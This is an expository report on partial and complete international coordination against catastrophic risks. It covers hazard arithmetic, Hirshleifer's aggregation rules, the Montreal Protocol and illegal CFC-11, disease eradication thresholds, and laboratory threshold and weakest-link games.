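# Partial and complete coordination against catastrophic risk from transformative technologies

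## What partial coordination means and how risk is counted

In partial coordination against catastrophic risk, some of the actors able to cause a worldwide disaster with a technology agree to hold back or take precautions, while others stay out, do less or give up early. Complete coordination would bind every such actor, strictly enough to remove the danger and for as long as the danger lasts. Most arrangements states have made are partial. India, Pakistan and Israel, for instance, built nuclear weapons and have never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Much of the theory comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who contributed nothing to them. Protection from a global disaster is a public good, so each actor has a reason to leave others to provide it.

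### Technology, catastrophe and coordination

A transformative technology is one that could change the conditions of life across the world, for good or ill. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* includes bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) in this class, because they might cure disease or soften climate change but could also do enormous damage through misuse or unintended effects. For advanced AI, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Nuclear weapons and solar geoengineering, which reflects sunlight back into space to cool the planet, also belong in this class.

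Writers set the threshold for a catastrophe in different places. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Global Catastrophes*, reserve the term "global catastrophic risks" for those that threaten the whole of human civilization. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* outlines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of devastation, which is the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion; the Second World War killed about 3% of the people then living. For the arithmetic below, the exact threshold matters less than having one, because a probability must refer to an event that either happens or does not.

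Coordination means that actors, which may be states, companies or laboratories, adjust what they do on the understanding that others will do the same. Those that have agreed to a restraint or safeguard, and keep to it, form the coalition; an outsider is any other actor able to affect the risk. No authority can force a sovereign state into a coalition, so economists ask whether an agreement would hold without outside enforcement. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the two usual tests. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no non-member would do better by joining. In the simplest models all countries are alike, so the number that sign matters much more than which ones do.

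For dangerous technologies, that simplification can mislead badly. Suppose ten laboratories produce a total risk of 5% a year. One reckless laboratory accounts for 2.75 percentage points of this, and the other nine account for 0.25 each. A coalition of the nine careful laboratories includes 90% of the actors but accounts for only 45% of the risk. The useful measure is therefore coverage, the share of the dangerous activity that the coalition controls.

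Coordination can be partial because some parties stay out, but also because an agreement that everyone joins asks for very little, as when developers promise to test for the worst dangers and otherwise carry on. An agreement can also be broad and strict but expire after a few years. Real treaties often fall short in several of these ways at once. The economist Scott Barrett made this point about the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for the think tank Resources for the Future. The United States had stayed out, China had joined but had no duty to cut its emissions, and Canada was more than 30% over its limit. Barrett wrote that global emissions would have kept rising even with American membership and perfect compliance.

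Each kind of shortfall needs its own remedy. Following earlier work by Hovi and colleagues, *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes the incentive to ratify with a deep commitment from the incentives to stay in the treaty and to comply with it. In this report, a signatory that secretly breaks its promise counts as an outsider, even if it is still listed as a member.

### How risk adds up over time

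Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The probability of catastrophe over a period depends on the hazard during that period and on how long the period lasts.

Take a constant hazard *h* and a period of *t* years, and cut the period into *n* short steps. The chance of getting safely through one step is 1 − *ht*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the steps grow shorter, the product approaches exp(−*ht*), where exp is the exponential function. The probability of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

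probability = 1 − exp(−hazard × time)

A hazard of 2% a year over 25 years gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. Adding the yearly risks would give 50%, which is too high because it counts the risk in later years even if the catastrophe has already happened. The difference is slight over short periods. For two years at 2%, the formula gives 3.9% and addition gives 4%.

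When the hazard changes from year to year, the formula applies to the sum of the yearly hazards. Ten years at 3% followed by ten at 1% give a cumulative hazard of 0.4 and a 33% probability of catastrophe. Hazards from independent sources of danger can be added in the same way. The world has to survive all of them, so the survival probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds the hazards in their exponents.

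The hazards are judgements, because there is no record of past civilizational collapses from which to calculate a rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about a scenario in which companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards. The experts expected less severe harm from all 24 AI risks on the list, but still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each risk and above 10% for five of them. The annual hazard implied by such a figure depends on the period it covers. A 5% probability over ten years corresponds to about 0.5% a year, and 5% over fifty years to about 0.1%.

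Uncertainty about the hazard also affects the calculation. If a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the risk over 25 years is half of 63%, or about 32%, because there is a 50% chance of no danger. Putting the average hazard of 2% into the formula would give 39%, which is too high.

### How separate efforts combine

Adding hazards is appropriate when the danger each actor poses does not depend on the others. Often, though, the value of one actor's precautions depends on what the others do. The standard tools for this case come from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Economists had generally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of individual contributions, but Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that many public goods follow other rules. He illustrated the point with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of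 Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so any extra height on the other dykes is wasted.

An aggregation rule defines how separate actors' efforts combine into the level of safety they all share. In the table, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the efforts of the *n* actors and *G* is that shared level. The third column applies each rule to the same four actors, three of whom contribute 3 units each while the fourth contributes nothing.

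| Rule | Formula | Result for 3, 3, 3, 0 | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *G* = *g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ | 9 | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest link | *G* = min(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ) | 0 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | *G* = max(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ) | 3 | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Threshold *T* | *G* = 1 if the sum reaches *T*, otherwise 0 | 1 if *T* is 8; 0 if *T* is 10 | Staying clear of a climate tipping point |

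So the same behaviour by a coalition of three out of four can achieve most of what is possible, nothing, or all of it, depending on how everyone's efforts combine. Hirshleifer introduced the sum, minimum and maximum rules, and later writers added the threshold. In Barrett's (2013) climate version of the threshold rule, a treaty can easily coordinate countries to avoid the danger point if they know exactly where it lies and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Where the net benefit is smaller, treaties typically fail.

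The rules affect players' motives as well as the totals. Brooks reproduces a small weakest-link game from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer in which two players can each pay 1, and each receives 2 only if both pay. A player who expects the other to pay gains 1 by paying and nothing by holding back, so neither has a reason to free ride. But mutual neglect is also stable, since a player who pays alone loses 1. Under best shot, one large effort makes the rest redundant, so everyone would prefer that someone else make it. In the laboratory, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the pattern that theory predicts, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. This is encouraging for weakest-link dangers only if the players want roughly the same level of protection. If one islander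 is content with a low dyke, a more worried neighbour does best to build low as well. Even players who all want to avoid a catastrophe may fail to. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, identified circumstances in which rational players act in ways that guarantee one.

Pure minimums and maximums are rare in practice. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) applied Hirshleifer's rules to problems between countries. They analysed less extreme versions called weaker link and better shot, which they took from earlier work by the economist Richard Cornes and by Sandler. In one of their weaker-link examples, a country that contributes one unit alone produces a benefit of 2 for each side. A second unit from the same country raises the benefit to 3, whereas a first unit from the laggard raises it to 4. Helping the laggard therefore does more good, but the leader's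 extra effort still adds something. In their better-shot example, the order reverses. The benefit starts at 4, and the leader's second unit raises it to 7, while the laggard's first raises it only to 6. They counted pest eradication and protection against computer viruses as weaker-link goods, and vaccine development as a better-shot good.

Brooks raises a more basic objection to Anarchia. Nothing in the story prevents a cautious islander from building a dyke around all of their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, each has a coast two side-lengths long, and enclosing a whole plot takes three. By building half as much again, the cautious one is safe whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour can then use the inner wall and build only two lengths, so the pair build five lengths where a shared ring would have needed four. Cooperation still saves money, but survival no longer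 depends on it. Before treating a danger as a weakest-link problem, one has to ask whether the careful can protect themselves separately. A country can stockpile vaccines against a neighbour's epidemic, but it can't preserve the ozone layer for itself alone.

### From dykes to future technologies

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) did the most to apply this scheme to global dangers. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced its table of five kinds of global public good. Three correspond to best shot, weakest link and sum. Barrett added mutual restraint, where safety depends on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. He also added coordination in a narrow sense, where countries need only do the same thing, such as adopting a common standard for measuring time. Mutual restraint can behave like a weakest-link problem. If a single violation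 is enough to do the damage, the least restrained actor determines the outcome.

The formulas have since become standard in modelling. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a formal framework for strategic scenarios, offers modellers a sum for a coalition's pooled resources, a maximum for its best-shot capacities and a minimum for its weakest-link constraints. Choosing among them means making a claim about the world, which is hard to check for technologies that do not yet exist. Ben Harack, in Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, argued that AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology may each lead to weakest-link risks, which would require the active participation of every major player. AI Impacts instead divided the problem into two tasks. Working out how to make a very capable AI system safe is, by itself, a best-shot task, because one success could serve everyone. Refraining from a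 race, or from seizing the benefits for one country, requires mutual restraint. A coalition could therefore be large enough to solve the safety problem but too small to secure that restraint.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by Bostrom puts the question in its most general form. It states the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, among other things, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg also described the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors tends to take a step that the others rightly avoid.

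### Ten developers, eight of whom stop

Suppose that ten developers are working on a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and that each adds 0.5% to the annual chance of one. Their combined hazard is 5% a year. If eight of them agree to stop and do so, coverage is 80% and the hazard falls to 1% a year. Over ten years, the probability of catastrophe drops from 39% to just under 10%.

The example uses invented numbers and assumptions that favor partial coordination: the developers are all alike, their risks are independent and add up, and the two outsiders don't change their behavior. If the risk depended only on the least careful developer, and that developer were one of the two outsiders, coordination among the other eight would not reduce it.

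Other partial agreements can produce the same figures over five years. All ten developers might keep working, with safeguards that cut each one's contribution to 0.1% a year. Or all ten might stop completely for four years and resume in the fifth. Over the five years, each of the three agreements leaves a cumulative hazard of 0.05 and a 4.9% probability of catastrophe, against 22% with no agreement. In the sixth year the hazard is 1% under the first two and 5% under the third, unless someone made the technology safer during the pause.

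The fall from 5% to 1% removes four-fifths of the yearly danger, but two developers are still at work, and a 1% yearly risk that never ends leads to catastrophe in the long run.

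## Risks that fall with each participant or once enough take part

Under the sum rule, as with the ten developers, each participant that stops removes its own share of the hazard, unless outsiders do more as a result.

Damage to the ozone layer comes close to being a risk that falls with each participant. The layer, which lies in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. When these gases reach the stratosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A tonne of CFCs does about the same harm whichever country it comes from, so each country that gives them up reduces the damage in proportion to what it used to emit.

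### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer on 16 September 1987. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries acted first and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the phase-out became global in 2010.

The usual theory of environmental treaties would not have predicted this. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) sets out the standard model. In an example with twenty identical countries, each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country that does it *q*²/2. A country acting only for its own benefit cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. If all twenty acted for their joint benefit, each would cut 20 units, for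 a total of 400 instead of 20. But countries would gain by leaving a treaty on those terms. Members of a coalition of *k* countries cut *k* units each. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting one unit, and the remaining members cut *k* − 1 units each. Leaving is profitable whenever the coalition has more than three members. The treaty that survives has three members cutting 3 units each and seventeen outsiders cutting 1 each, for a total of 26, which is 6 more than without a treaty, while full cooperation would add 380.

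Under the sum rule, partial participation always helps, but countries may sustain very little of it on their own.

Several things made ozone different. CFCs had reasonable substitutes, and *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that for most countries the calculated benefits of acting exceeded the costs, by enough that some influential states had reason to act alone. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them, so a manufacturer could no longer move its factory to a country outside the treaty and keep selling to customers inside it. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and a Multilateral Fund, described in WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, helps them meet the cost. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) identifies this fairness towards poorer countries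 as one of three principles behind the treaty's success, along with flexibility and accountability.

Barrett particularly emphasizes the trade restrictions. When only a few countries belong, a country loses little by being shut out of trade with them and may prefer to stay outside. Once most of the market is inside, staying out costs more than giving up CFCs. Each country then wants to join if enough others do, which turns a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. Trade restrictions may not work everywhere. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game at best. Members must be willing to carry out the threat even though restricting trade hurts them too. CFCs were a small part of world commerce, which made the threat credible.

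The results are good, though slow. If current policies continue, the ozone layer is expected to return to 1980 conditions in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the United Nations' World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, but long-term recovery was still on course, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

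### The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s

The protocol also shows what happens when someone cheats. CFC-11, used mainly in foam, accounts for about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Yet Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or 25%, after 2012.

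Researchers detected the new CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air at remote stations. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had meanwhile grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 after 2012 also tended to be rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, and the researchers traced the path of such air back to that region.

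Changes in stratospheric winds could have caused part of the slowdown. Montzka and colleagues simulated this and concluded that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half their main estimate, but that winds alone could not explain the slowdown. Old foam was an unlikely source, since the share of CFC-11 escaping from it each year would have had to double in fifteen years. The remaining explanation was unreported new production. Atmospheric chemists later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level.

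The violation did limited harm because the harm depends on total emissions. CFC-11 emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, fell to 54,000 before the cheating, and rose to 67,000 during it, which undid less than a twentieth of the reduction. The cheating still slowed the decline of total chlorine in the lower atmosphere by around 22%. Montzka expected minor damage if governments stopped the source soon and substantial delays otherwise (Technology Networks, *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again*). In 2019, Sandip Dhomse and colleagues estimated that ten years of illegal production for foam would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years, while emissions held at 67,000 tonnes a year would delay it by well over a decade.

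A legal exemption in the protocol may turn out to matter more than violations of it. The protocol exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that more is escaping than expected. Together with space debris, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The exemption remains despite universal membership because the members have not agreed to close it.

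### How many people have to be immune

When a danger ends once participation reaches a threshold, a coalition can eliminate it without including everyone. Infectious disease is the clearest case because the threshold can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Let *R*₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect, on average, in a population with no immunity. Suppose that a share *v* of the population is immune and that people mix at random. Only 1 − *v* of the people an infected person meets can now catch the disease, so each case leads to *R*₀(1 − *v*) new ones. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, which means

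*v* > 1 − 1/*R*₀

Most estimates of *R*₀ for smallpox lie between about 3.5 and 6. If it is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. If 70% of people are immune, each case causes an average of 1.5 more, so 100 cases lead to 150 and then 225. If 85% are immune, each case causes an average of 0.75 more, so 100 cases lead to 75 and then about 56, and the outbreak ends after about 400 cases, including the first 100. Smallpox can therefore die out even if a fifth of the population remains unprotected.

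Measles is far more contagious. With an *R*₀ of 15, 93% of people must be immune to reach the threshold. If a single dose protects 95% of those who receive it, 98% of people would need the dose. Health services give two doses partly for this reason.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that people mix at random. For example, a country might have twenty equal districts, with 92% of people immune to a disease with an *R*₀ of 5 in nineteen of them and only 50% immune in the last. The national average is almost 90%, well above the threshold. But if people in the last district mostly meet one another, each case there produces 2.5 more. The disease survives in that district and keeps travelling to the others.

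### Why smallpox ended and polio has not

Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States supplied money and staff. It also helped that smallpox infected only humans and that almost everyone who spread it had a visible rash. A single dose of the heat-stable vaccine protected people for years. Health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it, which stopped outbreaks even where general immunity was below 80%.

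Polio is much harder to detect because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis and most cause no symptoms, so the virus can circulate for months before a doctor notices it. Children also need several doses of vaccine. In rare cases, the live virus in the oral vaccine can regain its ability to paralyse and spread where few children are immune.

The campaign has still come very close to ending polio. Pakistan's cases fell from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025 (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026). In July 2026, with only three cases recorded that year, WHO spoke of a "historic opportunity" to end polio there and considered the next six to twelve months critical (Ahmed, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*, 2026). By 4 December the count was twelve. Four of those cases were in Bannu, a north-western district where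 insecurity has kept vaccinators away from some children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). At one paralysed child per 200 infections, twelve cases suggest about 2,400 infections.

Afghanistan, the only other country where wild poliovirus is still endemic, is doing worse. It had 42 cases by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025. Afghan health authorities blamed the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan, as Xinhua reported in *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). These two neighbouring countries can reinfect each other, and every other country has to keep vaccinating because of them.

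That continuing expense is the main difference between control and eradication. Control keeps a disease rare only while the vaccination programme continues, so the programme has to run for ever. If war, poverty or complacency has a 2% chance of interrupting it each year, the formula for constant hazards gives a 63% chance of at least one interruption in fifty years. Eradication removes the source of infection. The smallpox campaign cost roughly $300 million, and the world saves more than that every year on vaccination and treatment it no longer needs. The remaining risk comes from stored or manufactured virus.

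A simplified version of Barrett's smallpox game, from a lecture at Ruhr University Bochum (2021), shows how this affects governments' choices. Each country decides whether to vaccinate enough people to eliminate the disease at home. A country gets a payoff of 3 if it settles for ordinary control, and 2 if it pays for elimination while the disease continues elsewhere. If every country eliminates the disease, they can all stop vaccinating, which adds 4 to each country's payoff, for a total of 6. Each government therefore prefers elimination only if all the others eliminate the disease too. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on every country being able to vaccinate enough people. A government that doesn't control part of its own territory cannot eliminate the disease there, however much it would gain.

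### Can groups find a threshold together?

Disease thresholds come from biology, and vaccinators can estimate them. For other dangers, governments have to agree on a total effort and then share it out. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a version of this problem in the laboratory in 2008. Six players each received €40 and, without talking, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money; otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes this original set-up, in which the money raised paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

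When the risk of loss was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50% one of ten did, and at 10% none did. Paying makes no financial sense at 10%, because a player who gives nothing keeps €36 on average, against €20 for one who gives a fair share. At 90% those figures are €4 and €20, so all the groups had a strong reason to pay, but half still missed the target.

Barrett attributes these failures mainly to the ban on communication, and argues that a treaty should prevent them. Suppose that all six players have agreed to pay €20 and one withdraws. The remaining five can pay in €84 between them and stop there. The sixth player can then either add the missing €36, which leaves €4 for certain, or let the group fail, which leaves €4 on average. If the sixth player pays, the other five finish with €23.20 each and the sixth finishes with €4 instead of €20, so nobody would want to leave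 the agreement. This argument is persuasive for a game with fixed stakes, but it assumes that the five would refuse to pay more than €84 with everything they own at risk.

In the game experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could communicate their mood and expectations. Determined free riders ignored the messages, but the cooperative players became more willing to keep contributing when the group was behind.

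### What happens when nobody knows where the threshold is

Barrett's theory of approaching catastrophes adds a threshold to the model of twenty countries. Suppose the world must cut 600 units, or 30 per country, to avoid a catastrophe. Each country then pays 450 and receives 600 in ordinary benefits, for a net gain of 150. If the group ignored the threshold, each country could gain at most 200, minus its loss from the catastrophe. Prevention is therefore worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country more than 50.

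A single country, however, gains 420.5 by cutting one unit instead of 30, because it saves 449.5 in costs and gives up only 29 in ordinary benefits. It will keep its promise only if its loss from the catastrophe would be greater than 420.5. If the loss is that large, full participation sustains itself, and a treaty only has to coordinate what countries already want to do. If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, every country would be better off if all of them acted, but Barrett finds that with these numbers cooperation to avoid the catastrophe fails completely.

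All this requires that countries know where the threshold lies. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be changes little, because countries can reason from the average loss, but uncertainty about the threshold is far more damaging. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 500 and 700 with equal probability, and crossing it would cost each country 1,000. To be safe, the world needs to cut 700 units, or 35 per country. If one country cuts one unit less, the probability of catastrophe rises by half a percentage point. That unit is worth 120 to the group as a whole, but the country that skips it has an expected loss of only 5 from the added risk, plus 1 in ordinary benefits, and saves about 35. So it cuts less, and the others reason the same way. Once the total is below 500, catastrophe is certain and an extra unit from one country no longer changes the odds, so every country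 ends up cutting just one unit.

The countries would still coordinate if the catastrophe were bad enough. In this example, the loss to each would have to reach 6,800, compared with 578 if everyone knew the threshold was exactly 700. Barrett found that opportunities for such coordination are extremely limited, and that it made little difference whether the extreme possibilities were very unlikely or only fairly unlikely. Climate thresholds are uncertain too, and one well-known estimate placed the danger point for the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

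Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the theory in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten people played for money. They first proposed a collective target and pledged individual contributions, then decided privately how much to pay. In one version the threshold was 150 units. In another it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the players learned its value only after they had paid. Most groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, even if the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

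The collapse happened in stages. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), Barrett said that states' incentives may lead them to propose a weaker target than the one they know is best, pledge less than the weaker target requires, and then do less than they pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg later added a review process that exposed laggards, modelled on the Paris Agreement on climate change. Players set higher targets and pledged more, but paid hardly more than before, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

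These games are small, with modest sums at stake, and the theory behind them treats perhaps a century of decisions as if they were made at once. Real governments can learn as they approach the danger and change course. They are also tempted, as the players were not, to leave the harm to people not yet born. Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, include this harm to later generations in a model with a possible catastrophe, and ask whether a rescue at the last minute is realistic. Seeing the threshold would help governments coordinate, but if it becomes visible only when it is very close, they might have too little time to act.

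### Treaties that wait for enough members

Treaty drafters can create a threshold where the risk itself has none. A minimum-participation clause does this by delaying every state's obligations until enough states have ratified. The Montreal Protocol required eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, so eleven small countries could not have brought it into force. The Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement each required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, although Kyoto counted only the emissions of industrialised countries.

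Such a clause protects early joiners from bearing the cost alone. It also makes some ratifications decisive. After the United States rejected Kyoto, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia, which used its position to bargain before ratifying in 2004.

Setting the minimum at 100% may not prevent free riding, because the other countries could rewrite the clause if one refused to join. In the model of twenty countries without a catastrophe, each country would get 200 with the treaty in force and 19.5 without it, so all of them should sign. But if one refused, the other nineteen would still get 181.5 each by going ahead, and the country that refused would get 361.5. A country that expects the others to rewrite the clause therefore has a strong reason to hold out. Barrett (1998) concluded that the difficulty of deterring free riders limits cooperation more than the difficulty of making members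 comply. A minimum works best when members would abandon the treaty if too few joined, or when outsiders face a further penalty, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

A treaty that requires too many ratifications may never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it first. Several have not, so it has never entered into force, even though most states have joined.

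### When one actor is enough

One participant acting alone can avert some dangers. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no threat, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. With years of warning, one space agency with this ability could protect everyone from a dangerous asteroid of similar size, and countries without a space programme would neither help nor hinder the effort.

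Whether anyone pays for the protection depends on how much the most exposed country stands to lose. Suppose an asteroid threatens expected damage of $100 billion and a mission to deflect it costs $5 billion. A country that would bear a fifth of the damage stands to lose $20 billion, so it has reason to launch the mission by itself. If the damage is spread over 25 countries that would lose $4 billion each, none of them gains by paying alone, though together they would gain $95 billion. They need an agreement to share the cost, but two countries could split the $5 billion and still come out ahead.

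A single attempt can also fail. If each mission has a 70% chance of success and the missions fail independently, a second mission raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 91%. A backup mission by another country is then worth having, even though only one needs to succeed.

One laboratory's success in developing a vaccine can supply a design for the whole world, even if other laboratories fail. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protected people from smallpox. People kept dying of smallpox for another 180 years because using a vaccine to end the disease required action in every country where the virus still spread.

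## Risks set by the least careful actor

In the example of ten developers, stopping eight removed 80% of the hazard because all ten were equally dangerous. Suppose instead that eight careful developers each add 0.1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe and two careless ones each add 2.1%. The total is still 5% a year. If the eight careful developers stop, the hazard falls by 16% to 4.2% a year, and the probability of catastrophe over ten years falls from 39% to 34%. If nobody stops but the two careless developers become as careful as the rest, the hazard falls to 1% a year and the ten-year probability to just under 10%.

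Eight of the ten developers picked at random would account for 80% of the hazard on average, however unequal the ten are. The agreement covers only 16% because of which eight join. A voluntary agreement is likely to attract careful developers, since they give up least by signing. Others stay out because they would have to give up more to adopt safeguards or, as in the unilateralist's curse, because they sincerely believe the danger is small.

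### When the lowest effort decides

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how much safety a strict weakest-link rule produces when each actor chooses its own effort. An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Ten states share a defence that is only as strong as its weakest part, and each state loses 100 if the defence fails. When the lowest effort by any state is *x*, the chance of failure is exp(−*x*). A unit of effort costs nine of the states 1 each and costs the tenth 20, perhaps because its government barely controls its territory.

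A state keeps adding effort until the next bit costs as much as it saves, which happens when 100 × exp(−*x*) equals its cost per unit. The nine would prefer to reduce the chance of failure to 1%, but the tenth stops at 20%. Effort beyond the tenth state's level is wasted, so all ten settle at 20%. Varian's general result is that the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability. Larger groups are more likely to include a state like the tenth. If each state independently has a 2% chance of being one, the chance of including at least one is 33% in a group of twenty and 87% in a group of a hundred.

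If the ten states acted as one, they would weigh a total loss of 1,000 against a total cost of 29 per unit of effort, and would reduce the chance of failure to 2.9%. Each of the nine would gain about 15 after the cost of its extra effort, but the tenth would lose about 22. The tenth would therefore refuse an agreement that only required everyone to do more. If each of the nine also paid it 3, all ten would gain.

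Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, found that players need an agreement only if they differ, because identical players each already want the level of effort that is best for all. An agreement among unequal players fails unless some members pay others. With well-designed payments, an agreement that includes everyone can be stable, and inequality can even help. Their proposed payments give each member what it would get by leaving, plus a share of any surplus.

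In the example there is no surplus to share. A careful state that withdraws saves its payment of 3, and if the others continue, the chance of failure rises only from 2.9% to 3.1%. By the same test of stability, only one careful state would pay the tenth state, and the chance of failure would be 10.5%. An agreement is more likely to hold when one rich state pays several laggards. If any laggard left, the whole group would lose its gains, so the members can divide those gains so that none has a reason to leave.

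Penalties are an alternative to payments. Varian found that making actors compensate one another for every failure does not work under a weakest-link rule, since an actor that expects full compensation has little reason to take care. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard and only actors who fall below it pay. Each actor then does best by meeting the standard if the others do. After a worldwide catastrophe there may be no functioning court and no money to collect, so a regulator would have to act before anything went wrong, by penalising actors who fall below the standard.

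### Large groups and pairs in the laboratory

The idea that identical players need no agreement assumes that they will settle on the best available outcome. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested this with a game in which players cannot talk and each picks a whole number from 1 to 7. In the payoff table, which Devetag and Ortmann reproduce in *When and Why*, each player gets 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number picked in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and 70 cents if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns 10 cents.

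As in other weakest-link games, no one gains by free riding. Yet in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number picked was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and 12 of 14 reached 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of later experiments. The table gives the lowest number picked in the fifth round.

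| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

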